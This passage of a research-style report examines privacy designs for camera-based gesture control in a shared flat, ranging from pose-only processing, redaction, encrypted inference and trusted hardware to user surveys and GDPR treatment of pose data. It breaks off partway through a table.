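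That conclusion is too strong if the firmware is malicious. It could split a frame into pieces and send them disguised as joint coordinates. At the permitted rate, 546 records would carry the whole frame in about 66 seconds, and a frame compressed to 5,000 bytes would need only about eight seconds. The cap would prevent continuous video but not occasional stills, unless the filter also checked that the coordinates formed a plausible moving body. Even then, the firmware could hide a little data in the last digits of each coordinate. The filter would also have to run outside the camera's firmware, for example on a separate chip or the home router, because malicious firmware could switch off its own limit.

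The microcontroller's small memory provides some protection. Its working memory and storage together could hold at most 75 uncompressed frames, even if the software took up no space. Compressed frames would take up less room, but the chip still could not store an evening of video to upload later, as a phone could. An engineer could open the camera to check that the maker had not added a memory card or another storage chip.

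Another simple test is to disconnect the internet. If the screen still recognises a sweep, it does not need to upload video to do so. But it might save frames and send them once the connection returns, so the resident would also have to check how much data it sends then.

Stronger checks depend on the maker's cooperation. The maker could publish the firmware's source code for outside experts to inspect, along with a way to confirm that the camera's firmware was built from that code. *Privacy-Preserving Action Recognition* proposes running the privacy steps in a protected part of the chip, separate from the rest of the software. Some chips of this kind can also issue a signed statement identifying the program they have started. The statement would not prove that the program deletes frames, so someone would still have to inspect the code, both initially and after each update.

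The residents could avoid much of this for the screen's two existing commands, which need no hosted model. The camera could recognise both gestures and pass only the command to the music player. If the camera and player are separate devices, the residents could then block the camera's internet access at the router. If the two share one connection, as they would in most wall screens, the residents would again have to trust the firmware.

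## Tests of designs between raw video and pose only

A screen that recognises gestures from pose data alone cannot read an album cover or tell when someone taps the arm of the sofa. To support those commands without uploading the whole scene, a maker can have the device erase part of each image, send a description instead, or run the multimodal model at home. The device can also send full images to a server designed to keep even its operator from reading them.

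### Erasing people from the picture

Software has to find people before it can erase them, and it often misses someone who is slumped on a sofa or facing away. For *PrivacyLens*, Iravantchi, Krolikowski and colleagues (2024) built a camera that also detects body heat. One program draws boxes around people in the colour image, and another marks every pixel of the thermal image within the range of human skin temperature. The camera blanks everything either program marks, plus a margin, before it stores or sends anything. It can process eight frames a second on a small computer costing about $100.

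The researchers ran the camera in an office atrium, a public square and the living room of a family of five. They collected 3,261 images of people, about two-thirds of them in the living room. Students then searched the redacted images for faces, skin colour, hair colour, gender and body shape. The table shows the share of images in which they found none of these.

| Method | Student also saw the original | Student saw only the redacted image | Student also saw the original, wider masks |
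|---|---|---|---|
| PrivacyLens (colour and heat) | 97.8% | 99.1% | Already had a margin |
| Detectron2 (colour only) | 39.1% | 57.6% | 87.4% |
| YOLO (colour only) | 36.4% | 54.4% | 65.8% |

Without the originals for comparison, students still found personal details in nearly half the images from the colour-only methods. However, much of PrivacyLens's lead over Detectron2 came from the margin around its masks, which enlarged them by 14% on average. When the researchers enlarged Detectron2's masks by the same amount, the gap shrank from 59 percentage points to about 10.

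Heat sensing helps most with people the other programs miss altogether. YOLO left all five kinds of detail visible in 14.6% of images, Detectron2 in 3.1%, and PrivacyLens in none. Wider masks did not fix the failures of the other two.

Most of the details that PrivacyLens missed were at the edges of its masks, such as hair above a chair back, a child's foot or a hand. At its 0.9% failure rate, a wall screen that uploaded one frame a second would send about 130 images with such details in a four-hour evening with someone always in view. Fast gestures could make this worse, because the two cameras take their pictures at slightly different moments, so a moving hand may extend beyond its mask. The laptop with the bank statement would usually stay in the picture, since PrivacyLens removes only people and things of similar warmth. In one image, it erased part of a sofa that the sun had heated.

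Erasing the resident from the video also erases the gesture, so the camera can draw a stick figure in the resident's place. Software can then compare the hand's position with the positions of objects in the room, which pose data alone does not allow. In one test, ten people opened a refrigerator and moved a cup and a bowl around a kitchen, and the system detected 143 of 150 contacts between hands and objects. It counts a contact when the hand overlaps the object in the image, so a hand passing in front of the sofa's arm might register as a tap. The stick figure still shows the resident's proportions and way of moving.

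In a test of fall detection, the system and a program using the original video gave the same label to 178 of 198 events. This agreement doesn't show how many falls either program detected. The falls were staged, mostly by students.

PrivacyLens can also replace only the face with a standard one, which is close to what Google plans for its glasses. An existing exercise program counted all 300 squats correctly from these images. This version would keep an album cover visible, whereas erasing the whole person would probably blank a cover held in front of the chest. Replacing only the face would also leave the clothes, body and room visible.

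### Masking legs, cropping and shrinking

Romero and Markopoulou (2023), in *GaitGuard*, tried to hide how people walk in video recorded by a mixed-reality headset. The headset's operating system does not let developers alter the camera stream, so a companion phone receives every frame. The phone finds each person, fills the lower half of the body with its average colour and passes the frame on. This delays the video by about an eighth of a second, and the stream still runs at 29 frames a second.

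The researchers filmed 20 people walking back and forth over about two and a half metres. With the legs masked, a tool that measures step timing lost 64% of its accuracy, but a neural network for the same purpose lost only 36%. Blurring, a common way to hide faces, reduced accuracy by just 4.5% on average. Small patches over the hips and ankles also had little effect, possibly because pose estimators can infer hidden joints from visible ones.

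These figures measure how well software could recover a person's steps, not whether it could identify the walker. Neither tool had been trained on masked video, as an adaptive attacker's would be. In the walking experiment by Hanisch and colleagues, removing the legs barely reduced identification, and GaitGuard also leaves the face visible. The wall screen could mask legs without affecting arm gestures, but the residents would gain little privacy.

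Cropping removes much more. If the device finds the hand and uploads only a small square around it, a hosted model can distinguish a thumbs-up from a fist without receiving the faces or the laptop. The square does not show where the hand is in the frame, so the device would also have to send the square's coordinates for the model to recognise a sweep. The crop still shows rings, scars, skin colour and the shape of the hand, and it may show anything directly behind the hand. A crop wide enough to show an album cover would often include the resident's face.

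Shrinking the whole picture removes fine detail. If an image 144 pixels wide covers three metres of the room, a face is about seven pixels wide and a hand about four. A raised arm is still visible at that size, but a thumbs-up is not. The finger detail that some gestures need therefore disappears before the face does. Even when both are gone, the picture still shows how many people are in the room and roughly what they are doing.

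### Altering images so that a model refuses

Another method keeps the picture looking normal but changes it so that a model declines private questions. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Who Can See Through You?*, adjust the pixels to minimise

−0.6 × log P(refusal to private questions) + 0.4 × log P(refusal to ordinary questions)

where P is the probability that the model refuses, and the program averages each logarithm over several questions. No colour value may change by more than 6 levels on a scale of 255. The formula rewards refusals to questions about income or health and penalises refusals to questions such as what colour the sofa is.

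The researchers tested this on 522 photos and three open models. The models answered 77–94% of private questions about the original photos and 14–25% about the altered ones. They still answered 89–95% of ordinary questions after the change. These figures count all answers, right or wrong. The protection was weaker for private questions that the researchers had not used to alter the photos. Two of the models answered 32% and 36% of those.

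The method needs access to the model's internal calculations, which companies don't normally give for hosted models. An image altered for one model had little effect on most others, so the protection could stop working if the provider updates its model. Each image can take up to 1,200 rounds of adjustment, which would be hard to do in a live interface. The altered image also looks almost the same to a person, so a contractor or intruder could still see everything in it.

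*When Visual Privacy Protection Meets Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train an anonymiser without access to the hosted model's internals. The training program changes all the anonymiser's settings slightly in a random direction, then by the same amount in the opposite direction. It sends the hosted model an image from each version and compares the errors in the answers. The estimated effect of each setting is

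[E(θ + cΔ) − E(θ − cΔ)] / (2cΔ)

where θ is the setting, E is the model's error, c is the size of the change and Δ is randomly +1 or −1. A separate model measures how much personal information remains. At each step, the training concentrates on whichever goal, privacy or usefulness, is further from its target.

The estimates are noisy, so training takes many paid requests, though the researchers reduce the number by reusing information from earlier steps. They report that the hosted model can still recognise actions and answer questions about the altered images. A maker using this method should train the anonymiser on volunteers' footage, because it may hide very little from the provider early in training. The method's privacy also depends on the model that checks for personal information. A stricter test would train new identification models on the anonymiser's output, as Carr and colleagues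 did with pose data.

### Sending features or a description

A neural network processes an image in stages. The device can run the early stages and upload the resulting numbers, called features or embeddings, to a server that runs the rest. These numbers can't be viewed as a picture, but they may contain enough information to reconstruct one.

To attempt this, an attacker runs the same early stages on a large collection of other images and trains a second network to turn the resulting features back into those images. The attacker then applies that network to the features from the wall screen. In *Position*, Zou, Yue and colleagues (2026) reconstructed faces with recognisable facial features from the output of a modern image encoder. Some of the researchers work for RayNeo, a smart-glasses maker. Their examples show that such reconstruction is possible, but not how often it succeeds.

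In *PerceptionGuard*, Muthineni (2026) measured how closely an image could be reconstructed from three kinds of phone upload: features, a scene graph and a caption. A scene graph is a structured list of objects, their positions and any text in the image. The caption is a sentence or two with names, faces and places removed. A similarity score of 1 means the reconstructed image is identical to the original. Accuracy and cost are relative to sending GPT-4o the full image. The accuracy figures come from questions that blind people asked about their own photos.

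| Upload | Accuracy | Similarity without protection | Similarity with protection | Stated cost | Cost implied by the paper's token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 97% | 0.73 | 0.41 with filtering, 0.38 with noise | 0.38 | 0.38–0.42 |
| Scene graph | 93% | 0.31 | 0.18 with redaction | 0.29 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Caption | 78% | 0.14 | 0.09 with redaction | 0.22 | 0.14–0.19 |

Muthineni treats a similarity below 0.3 as resistant in practice, so the features fail that standard even with protection. A low score does not make the other uploads private. A scene graph that lists a hospital bed, a drip stand and a prescription bottle reveals a health problem even if nobody can reconstruct an image of the room. For the flat, the scene graph could include the text of the bank statement if redaction missed it.

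Muthineni claims that scene graphs cut the cost of the hosted model by 71%, but the token counts suggest a smaller saving. Scene graphs average 380 tokens, compared with 680 for an image, which is a saving of 44%, or 41% when the 45 tokens for each question are added to both. Muthineni also reports that the phone answered 34% of the blind users' questions without the cloud, but even allowing for that, the cost would be about 37–39% of the original instead of 29%. It is also unclear how GPT-4o could have read the features, since its standard developer service accepts images and text, not another model's internal numbers.

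The privacy results have a similar problem, because the results table marks reductions of 0.11, 0.05 and 0.02 in an attack's score as meeting Muthineni's target of at least 0.15. The attack tests whether an image was in the training data, which would reveal little about what a resident was doing in a newly uploaded image. The deployment was simulated, and Muthineni notes that an attacker who knew the defences might do better.

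The experiments used still images, so they don't test gestures that involve movement. A scene graph from one frame could record a raised palm, but the device would have to compare several frames to report a sweep. A scene graph could support commands that pose data cannot, such as reading an album title or the date on a letter. The maker could limit the privacy loss by sending only that title or date.

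### Running the multimodal model at home

The ear-worn camera built by Tussa and colleagues processes photos on the owner's phone instead of in the cloud. When the owner asks about something in view, a small vision model, FastVLM, interprets the photo on an iPhone 14, and the phone sends a spoken answer to the earpiece. A typical query takes two to three seconds.

That is fast enough for a question about a letter but too slow for skipping a song. The researchers tested the system mainly among themselves and did not report how accurately it answered questions about images. The earpiece weighs about 30 grams, and its battery lasts about two hours if it listens constantly for the wake word. A wall screen, by contrast, has mains power and room for a larger processor.

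The phone keeps transcripts and scene descriptions in encrypted storage, but anyone who can unlock the app may be able to read them. A screen shared by four flatmates would need to delete these records quickly or keep each person's separate.

Small local models have been much less accurate than hosted ones. In Muthineni's tests, models running only on the phone reached about 62% of GPT-4o's accuracy on the blind users' photos and 58% on questions about documents. One of the phone models was Gemma 3, with four billion parameters. Gemma 3 and GPT-4o are both old by late-2026 standards, and the tests used still images, so the results do not show how much less accurate current local models are than hosted ones on video.

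For a fixed set of gestures, the maker may not need a general-purpose model. In an experiment by Käs and colleagues, a trained video classifier was far more accurate than a hosted Gemini model. A similar classifier running in the flat could be trained to recognise a tap on the sofa, and no video would have to leave the flat. The maker would need training clips of each command.

### Servers that their operator cannot read

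Trusted hardware lets a device use a large hosted model while limiting what the provider can see. The server decrypts and processes data in a protected environment that administrators are not supposed to be able to inspect. Before sending anything, the device checks the server through remote attestation:

1. The server's hardware calculates a fingerprint of the software it has started.
2. It signs the fingerprint with a secret key that outsiders cannot copy if the hardware is secure.
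3. The device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of approved software.
4. If they match, the device encrypts its data so that only that server can read it.

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple publishes the fingerprints of the software its servers run, and the phone sends data only to servers whose software is on that public list. Outside researchers can inspect published copies of the software. Google's Private AI Compute, announced in 2025, uses attestation and encryption to protect data that its Gemini models process on Google's own AI chips.

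Attestation has the same limit on a server as on a camera's chip, because someone still has to inspect the code. The wall screen's maker could also undo the protection by sending frames through its own server first. Muthineni objects that trusted hardware doesn't stop a cloud provider from observing what a device sends. That is true if an ordinary server decrypts the data on the way, but not if only the protected environment has the key.

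Heya and Arefin note that trusted hardware is also vulnerable to insiders with special access and to side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from effects such as the time a calculation takes. They cite Foreshadow, a 2018 attack that extracted secret keys from Intel's protected environment. An attacker with a stolen signing key could make an unprotected server appear trusted. Foreshadow is not evidence that Apple's or Google's systems share the Intel flaw.

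Encryption also leaves the size and timing of uploads visible. Zou and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers inferred people's daily activities from bursts of data in encrypted video. This works because compressed video usually needs more data when something moves. The wall screen could hide the pattern by sending files of equal size at regular intervals. STICKFIGURE's records already have a fixed size, but the camera stops estimating poses when nobody moves, so its traffic could still reveal those periods.

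### Recognising encrypted gestures

Some methods let servers calculate with data that none of them can read. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers, and only someone with the key can decrypt the result. Secret sharing splits each number into pieces that look random and gives each piece to a different server. To add 7 and 3, for example, a device could split 7 into 12 and −5, and 3 into −20 and 23. One server adds 12 and −20 to get −8, the other adds −5 and 23 to get 18, and the device adds these results to get 10. Multiplication takes more steps and requires the servers to exchange messages.

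Heya and Arefin recognised gestures from a smartwatch using software that relies mainly on secret sharing. Nine people wrote the letters A, B, C and E in the air. The system reduced each movement to 96 measurements, encrypted them and passed them to a small neural network.

The network recognised 92.59% of gestures in encrypted data and 94.44% in unencrypted data. The higher figure appears in the paper's summary without a note that it comes from unencrypted data. The loss of accuracy from encryption may be even smaller than this difference, because the network appears to have processed 54 test gestures. If so, the percentages correspond to 50 and 51 correct answers.

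Encryption slows recognition far more. On a desktop graphics card, recognising one gesture took 6.1 milliseconds with encryption and 0.028 without, about 220 times as long. On the Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI models, it took 46 milliseconds with encryption and 0.3 without. Both encrypted times are fast enough for skipping a song, though servers at separate companies would add network delay.

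The network has only about 45,000 parameters, whereas multimodal models have billions. Muthineni estimates that homomorphic encryption would take seconds to minutes for one image. Encrypted processing is therefore more practical for keypoints than for video. It would keep the servers from seeing body proportions and movement style, which ordinary pose data exposes. With secret sharing, this protection holds only if the servers don't combine their pieces of the data.

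A network this small could also run on the wall screen itself, without uploading anything. Encryption would mainly help a maker that wanted to use a gesture model another company refused to release.

### What each design reveals

The table applies these designs to the wall screen. "Recipients" means the maker, the model provider and anyone who obtains their stored data.

| Design | What others could learn | Who could learn it | Commands it could support |
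|---|---|---|---|
| People replaced with stick figures | The room, body proportions, movement and occasional hair or skin | Recipients | Pausing, skipping, pointing at a lamp |
| Legs masked | Faces, clothes, the room and upper-body movement | Recipients | Arm and hand gestures, album covers, letters |
| Crop around the hand | Hand shape, skin, jewellery and anything just behind the hand | Recipients | Pausing and thumbs-up; skipping if the device adds coordinates |
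| Shrunken picture | The number of people, the layout of the room and large movements | Recipients | Pausing; skipping with enough frames |
| Image altered to prompt refusals | Nearly everything in the original | Recipients, by eye or with another model | Whatever the hosted model still answers |
| Features | Possibly a recognisable copy of the image | Recipients who can reconstruct it | Many commands, if the provider accepts features |
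| Scene graph or caption | Objects, activities and any text that redaction misses | Recipients | Reading album covers and letters; pausing |
| Multimodal model at home | Whatever the device stores | Anyone with access to the device or control of its software | Commands that the local model recognises quickly enough |
| Trusted hardware | The size and timing of uploads; full video if the protection fails | Network observers and the provider; attackers who break the hardware | Whatever the hosted model recognises |
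| Encrypted gesture recognition | The size and timing of uploads; the gesture data if servers combine their pieces | Network observers; the servers' operators | A small set of trained gestures |

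## What users and clinicians say in surveys

Hiding people in the picture doesn't help the wall screen's maker if customers still refuse to have the camera. Most research on opinions of such designs comes from assisted living, where cameras are used to detect emergencies in older people's homes. An older person might accept some loss of privacy to be found after a fall, but probably not to control music by gesture. Customers may therefore resist the wall screen more than these surveys suggest.

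### Choosing between filters

*Shapes of You?* (Offermann, Wilkowska and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2020 survey of 161 adults in Germany. The respondents watched short videos of a person eating, undressing and falling, each in its original form and in four altered versions: blurred, pixelated, "grey" (an embossed effect) and with an avatar replacing the person. They then chose how they would want relatives, doctors or nurses to see them in each situation.

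| Choice | Eating | Undressing | Falling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original video | 15.7% | 6.3% | 36.6% |
| Blurred | 18.0% | 11.9% | 12.4% |
| Pixelated | 9.3% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Grey | 6.8% | 8.2% | 14.9% |
| Avatar | 30.2% | 26.4% | 14.3% |
| No camera | 19.5% | 32.1% | 12.4% |

The most common single choice for undressing was no camera, but two-thirds of respondents chose some form of filming. Respondents were told to imagine they had already decided to install the system, so these choices do not show how many people would want one.

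Offermann and colleagues asked respondents to rate their intention to use each option on a scale from 1 to 6, with a midpoint of 3.5. The avatar averaged 3.31, pixelated video 3.26, blurred video 3.15 and grey video 2.83, all below the midpoint. Respondents rated the avatar clearly highest for protecting privacy, but they also thought it the most likely to be misread, which matters if a nurse has to judge whether someone is hurt.

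The researchers also compared respondents who were open to such cameras with those who were not, and the two groups did not differ noticeably in age or health. Of the privacy filters, those open to cameras rated blurred video highest (3.63). The others rated the avatar highest (3.20), but no higher than the first group rated it (3.42).

None of the four filters was a stick figure. Offermann and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which potential users of home cameras rated silhouettes and skeletons the least intrusive of several options and real video the most intrusive. Respondents also thought real video represented them best, and were reluctant to use any of the options.

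In the 2020 scenario, the cameras recorded ordinary video around the clock, and the software applied the chosen filter only when somebody opened a recording. Respondents were judging what a relative or nurse would see on a screen. Their answers are weak evidence of what they think a company should be allowed to store, and uploading video and uploading pose data differ mainly in what the company can store.

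### Trying the filters in person

Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues (2024) note in *I Don’t Want to Become a Number* that participants in 9 of 22 earlier studies had no direct contact with the camera technology they were asked about. They built a working system and tested it in Bologna, Italy, with 13 people aged 65 or over and 16 staff of a centre for assistive technology, including therapists, psychologists and technicians. The participants walked around, sat down and used a phone while a large screen showed them live through each filter.

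Both groups ranked the avatar first. A 74-year-old woman liked it because "everybody's wearing a red shirt, everybody's just the same". Both groups considered blurring and pixelation weak, and a 73-year-old woman said she could still recognise herself in the pixelated picture. Another option removed the person from the picture. Some participants ranked it first, while others ranked it last, partly because an empty room gave them no way to tell whether the system was working.

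Almost everyone approved of a function that removed the filter and showed the real person after a fall. Only one of the older participants rejected the system outright, saying she wanted more doctors, not more cameras. Several others attached conditions, such as being able to switch it off. The researchers had built the system and recruited through the centre, so participants may have been more favourable than other people their age.

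Some staff doubted that an avatar makes anyone anonymous. An occupational therapist pointed out that people who install the camera in their parents' home know who the two avatars are. One of the centre's leads said anonymity makes little sense for someone who lives alone. The same reasoning applies to a flat with only four residents.

### Intimate activities

Han and Wu justify their pose-only camera partly by saying that acceptance of video in assisted living "falls sharply" for undressing and other intimate activities. One of the two studies they cite, *Eyes on privacy* (Maidhof, Offermann and Ziefle, 2023), surveyed 146 people in Germany and Bulgaria with an average age of 37 and found a more modest drop.

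Maidhof and colleagues first asked, without mentioning cameras, how much privacy 25 everyday activities require. On a scale from 1 to 4, average ratings ranged from 1.43 for gardening to 3.90 for sex. Washing dishes averaged 1.82, meeting friends 2.25, chatting 2.55 and showering 3.55.

They then described three emergencies that a home camera might detect and asked respondents, on a scale from 1 to 6, whether they would use such a camera.

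| Situation | Emergency | Intention to use a camera | Concern about invasion of privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household chores | A fire | 4.07 | 4.13 |
| Time with friends or family | Forgotten medicine | 3.78 | 4.49 |
| Showering, using the toilet or changing clothes | A fall | 3.57 | 4.71 |

Intention to use a camera fell by half a point between chores and intimate activities, and even the lowest average was slightly above the midpoint of the scale. The difference is statistically significant, but Han and Wu's word "sharply" overstates it. The activities were also paired with different emergencies, so some of the gap could reflect how useful respondents thought a camera would be in a fire or a fall. "Sharply" better fits the survey by Offermann and colleagues, where 36.6% of respondents accepted original video of a fall but only 6.3% accepted it of undressing.

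The figures on social activities are more relevant to a living-room screen, and they suggest that bedrooms and bathrooms are not the only sensitive places. Respondents were significantly less willing to have a camera on while spending time with friends than while doing chores. The difference between social and intimate activities was smaller and not significant.

Maidhof and colleagues cite earlier surveys in which people objected least to cameras in the living room, home office and kitchen. But in another survey, media use was among the home activities that people most often said they would not want recorded, along with intimacy, personal appearance, and cooking and eating. A screen that plays music and faces the sofa would record a lot of media use.

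### Clinicians and care staff

The team behind AIGaitor, a system that analyses how patients walk, surveyed 74 rehabilitation clinicians about barriers to using this kind of technology. Privacy was the third most common answer at 64.9%, after operating cost at 79.7% and training at 68.9%. Only three more clinicians named training than privacy.

These percentages show how many clinicians named each barrier, but not how serious they thought it was. A clinic that considered a system useful might find the money for it but still refuse to upload patient video on any terms. Extracting poses on the device could ease the privacy problem, but staff would still need training.

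Cost was also the main obstacle for the older people in Bologna, according to Mujirishvili and colleagues. Privacy came up as an obstacle mostly among the staff, who expected older people to object more than they did. Two of the older participants thought the filters protected them more than they needed. Clinicians who name privacy as a barrier may be overestimating how much their patients mind, or may be thinking of their own duty to keep records confidential.

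Hiding more of the picture could also make clinicians trust a system less. One of the Bologna therapists valued cameras over other sensors because she could see what had happened. A member of the technical team said that family doctors would not rely on a single vital-sign reading from such a system because it is not a medical device.

### What people think a model can infer

Respondents in the assisted-living surveys mainly imagined people watching them. For *Through Their Eyes* (2025), Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead interviewed 17 people in China, at least 11 of them students, about what a multimodal AI model could work out from videos posted on social media. The interviewees described their beliefs about such models and their past experiences with them.

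Fourteen of them said models can infer location, and nine of these described cases where it had happened. One was "dumbfounded" when a model identified the street from a photo of a pigeon. Another said a model had named the right province at first but was wrong later. Thirteen mentioned age or gender, and seven mentioned income, which they generally considered harder to infer. That order roughly matches the benchmark of everyday videos, in which models were much more accurate on gender and age than on income.

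The interviewees could not always tell where a model's information came from. One had sent only a photo of themselves and was alarmed when the reply included their name and where the photo was taken. Photo files often contain location coordinates, and the app may have taken the name from the account. Someone who believes the model worked everything out from the picture might blur the background but leave the coordinates in the file.

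Eight interviewees feared that strangers could use a model to identify or harass them, and seven feared fraud, unwanted advertising or the sale of their data. To protect themselves, seven blurred or otherwise altered what they posted, and ten held some material back. One interviewee estimated that pixelating sensitive details works about 80% of the time. That may be optimistic, given the experiment in which a model still named the right city after researchers erased the shopfront it first relied on. Four interviewees doubted that their precautions would work against advanced AI, and two valued them partly for psychological comfort.

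One interviewee pointed out that a video several minutes long is harder to edit than a photo. Residents with a wall screen could not edit anything, because the screen would upload each frame immediately. Ten of the 17 interviewees wanted platforms to protect privacy automatically, for example by detecting sensitive details and offering to hide them.

People may also find it tedious to hide objects one at a time. In tests with 24 users, *VisGuardian* (2026) found that they preferred to hide related objects in groups when controlling what augmented-reality glasses could show of their homes. Pose extraction removes all objects automatically, which saves users the effort but means they can't choose to keep one visible, such as an album cover.

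### Guests and other bystanders

Respondents in assisted-living surveys are mostly the people the camera is meant to help. Bystanders to camera glasses generally want to be asked before they are recorded and to control who receives the footage, but wearers are less willing to ask them or give them that control.

Wearers of camera glasses feel some responsibility toward bystanders. For *In Focus, Out of Privacy* (Bhardwaj, Ponticello and colleagues, 2024), 15 participants, including existing owners and newcomers, kept a diary for 14 days while using camera glasses around others. They thought that the signals warning bystanders of recording were ineffective and that the design of the glasses hides the camera from people who don't know about it. They wanted signals that bystanders would notice, but also subtler ones that would not draw attention.

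The owner of a home camera can have the same conflict. One of the older women in Bologna worried about explaining the system to visitors, because a person might not want everyone to know they use it. A resident who is embarrassed about needing help may not mention the camera, so the visitor has no chance to object. The flatmates are less likely to be embarrassed about a music screen, but they could forget to tell the visiting friend.

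According to *See Me If You Can* (2026), most tools for protecting bystanders from camera glasses leave the work to the bystanders, who have to opt out. The friend on the sofa could not opt out, because nobody had mentioned the camera. Extracting poses on the device would at least hide their face and clothes by default.

### Worry, behaviour and knowledge

People's statements about privacy are a poor guide to their behavior. Maidhof and colleagues acknowledge this about their own survey, whose respondents were imagining a camera they did not have. One interviewee in *Through Their Eyes* knew how to remove sensitive details from personal posts but took no precautions. Another said that hiding information takes so much effort that many people give up part of their privacy.

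Survey answers can overstate or understate how much people will object to a camera in practice. People who reject cameras in a survey may later buy one because it is cheap or useful, and may stop noticing it. In the diary study, Bhardwaj and colleagues found that newcomers thought more critically about the glasses than existing owners did. Owners may have grown used to the glasses, or people with fewer worries may have been more likely to buy them. Conversely, someone who accepts a camera in principle may find it unpleasant to live with. *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies*, a review of 22 studies, reports that being filmed made some people uncomfortable and changed how they behaved. A better test for the wall screen would record how often residents cover the camera or switch it off over several months.

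Surveys also cannot establish whether a filter makes people anonymous, because respondents can judge only what they see. Programs can identify people from joint positions alone, and an avatar that copies a person's movements may preserve some of the same cues, even if it looks anonymous without the person's face or clothes. Offermann and colleagues told their respondents that the filters had been developed to make people unrecognisable, so the avatar's high privacy score partly reflects that description.

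Information can change such opinions. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Ma and others in which a language-model tool made participants more aware that AI can infer their location and encouraged them to value greater control. A similar experiment could ask people to rate a stick figure, tell them how often programs identify someone from one, and ask them to rate it again. A control group that rated it twice without the information would show how much of the change came from the information.

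Many people might still prefer the stick figure. More than a quarter of the respondents in Germany chose an avatar for undressing, and some of them may have cared more about not being seen naked than about being anonymous. A stick figure would keep them from being seen naked even if a program could identify them.

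## How privacy law treats video and pose data

Most privacy law depends on whether someone can be identified, though some people care more about being seen. European law covers information about anyone who could reasonably be singled out from others, and several American laws cover body measurements that identify a person. Sending pose data instead of video would therefore free the wall screen's maker from its duties under these laws only if nobody could reasonably identify the residents from their keypoints.

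### Four kinds of data under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, distinguishes four kinds of data that matter here.

| Kind of data | Meaning | Example from the flat |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Information relating to an identified or identifiable person | A video frame of a resident on the sofa |
| Pseudonymised | Data that nobody can attribute to a person without extra information, which the holder keeps separately and protects | Keypoints filed under a random code, with the customer list in another database |
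| Anonymous | Information that does not relate to an identifiable person | The number of sweeps by all customers in a month |
| Biometric | Personal data from technical processing of someone's body or behaviour that allows or confirms unique identification | A profile of arm proportions and movement that picks out one flatmate |

The company that decides why and how to process personal data is the controller, and a company that handles the data on its behalf is a processor. A controller needs a legal basis, such as consent or a legitimate interest that people's rights do not override. It must also tell people what it collects, protect the data and delete it when it is no longer needed. These rules do not apply to anonymous data.

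A person can be identifiable without a name. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together Europe's privacy regulators, and its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) define identifying people as distinguishing them from others in a given context, which makes it possible to treat them differently. One example is the only person on a street who is wearing a black suit and walking a dog. In the flat, "the one with the long forearms" could be enough to identify someone. The EDPB adopted the guidelines as a draft, and the public consultation ran until October 30, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

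Pose data fits the GDPR's definition of biometric data better than video does, because it already results from technical processing of the body. But the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data apply only when someone uses it to identify a person uniquely. Those rules don't apply to a screen that just checks whether a wrist is above a shoulder. If the screen recognised which flatmate was moving in order to choose a playlist, its maker would normally need explicit consent, whether the screen used faces or keypoints.

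Hamburg's privacy regulator made a similar distinction in a September 2026 report on Meta's glasses. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the regulator separated detecting a face to mask it from biometric identification, which compares the face with those of known people.

### The ruling in EDPS v SRB

In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether data can be personal for its sender but not for its recipient. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a Spanish bank. It sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte under alphanumeric codes and kept the information that linked the codes to people. Some shareholders and creditors complained that the SRB had not told them it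 would share data with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

The press release on the ruling, Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), reports two findings that matter for pose data:

- Pseudonymised data is not personal data in every case and for everyone. It may be personal for the sender but not for a recipient who cannot identify anyone.
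- The SRB still had to tell people about Deloitte, because that duty depended on whether the data was personal for the SRB when it collected the comments.

According to the judgment, as published on the legal research site Lexploria, the first finding holds only if Deloitte can neither undo the pseudonymisation nor identify people in other ways, such as by cross-checking the comments against other information. The case arose under a separate law for EU institutions, but the Court interprets that law's definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's.

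The second finding means that the wall screen maker must tell residents that a model provider receives their keypoints, even if the provider could never identify them. The keypoints are personal data for the maker because it knows which account each one came from.

### A provider that receives only keypoints

The provider's duties depend first on whether it is working for the maker. Under the EDPB's draft guidelines, data that is personal for a controller is also personal for its processor. Otherwise, a controller could escape the law by outsourcing the work. A provider that uses a hosted model to recognise sweeps on the maker's instructions would therefore be processing personal data even if it received only coordinates.

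A provider could challenge that view because the guidelines are not binding and the Court considered Deloitte's own ability to identify people, even though the SRB had hired it. However, Deloitte may have worked more independently than the provider of a hosted model does.

If the provider keeps the keypoints for its own purposes, such as training a model, the relevant test is whether the provider itself can identify people. The law can be read in two ways in that situation.

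On one reading, pose data is identifiable because experiments have repeatedly identified people from it, in one case among more than 55,000 players. The draft guidelines partly support this reading. They describe detailed records with many values per person as the easiest to re-identify, and a tracker that finds 33 keypoints in three dimensions 30 times a second produces 2,970 numbers a second. They also warn against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, and they do not treat a contractual promise as equivalent to a legal ban.

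On the other reading, a recipient without reference recordings cannot reasonably identify anyone. The programs in most of those experiments had learned from labelled recordings of the same people, which a model provider may not have. The law considers only means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology, according to Mondaq's *Major contributions by the CJEU on the concepts of pseudonymisation*. The risk of identification must be insignificant but need not be zero. The EDPB also discounts a technique that correctly identifies one person in a dataset if its user cannot tell which match is correct. The linkage program in the gym example has a similar weakness.

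The second reading is convincing for a single short clip from an unknown home, but much weaker for a wall screen that sends poses every evening under the same device code. In another of the guidelines' examples, an advertising company receives no names but uses pseudonyms to follow people across websites, and those people are still identifiable. A provider that sorted one device's poses by body could likewise treat each of four flatmates differently without learning their names.

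These facts would help decide a particular case:

| Question | Suggests personal data | Suggests anonymous data |
|---|---|---|
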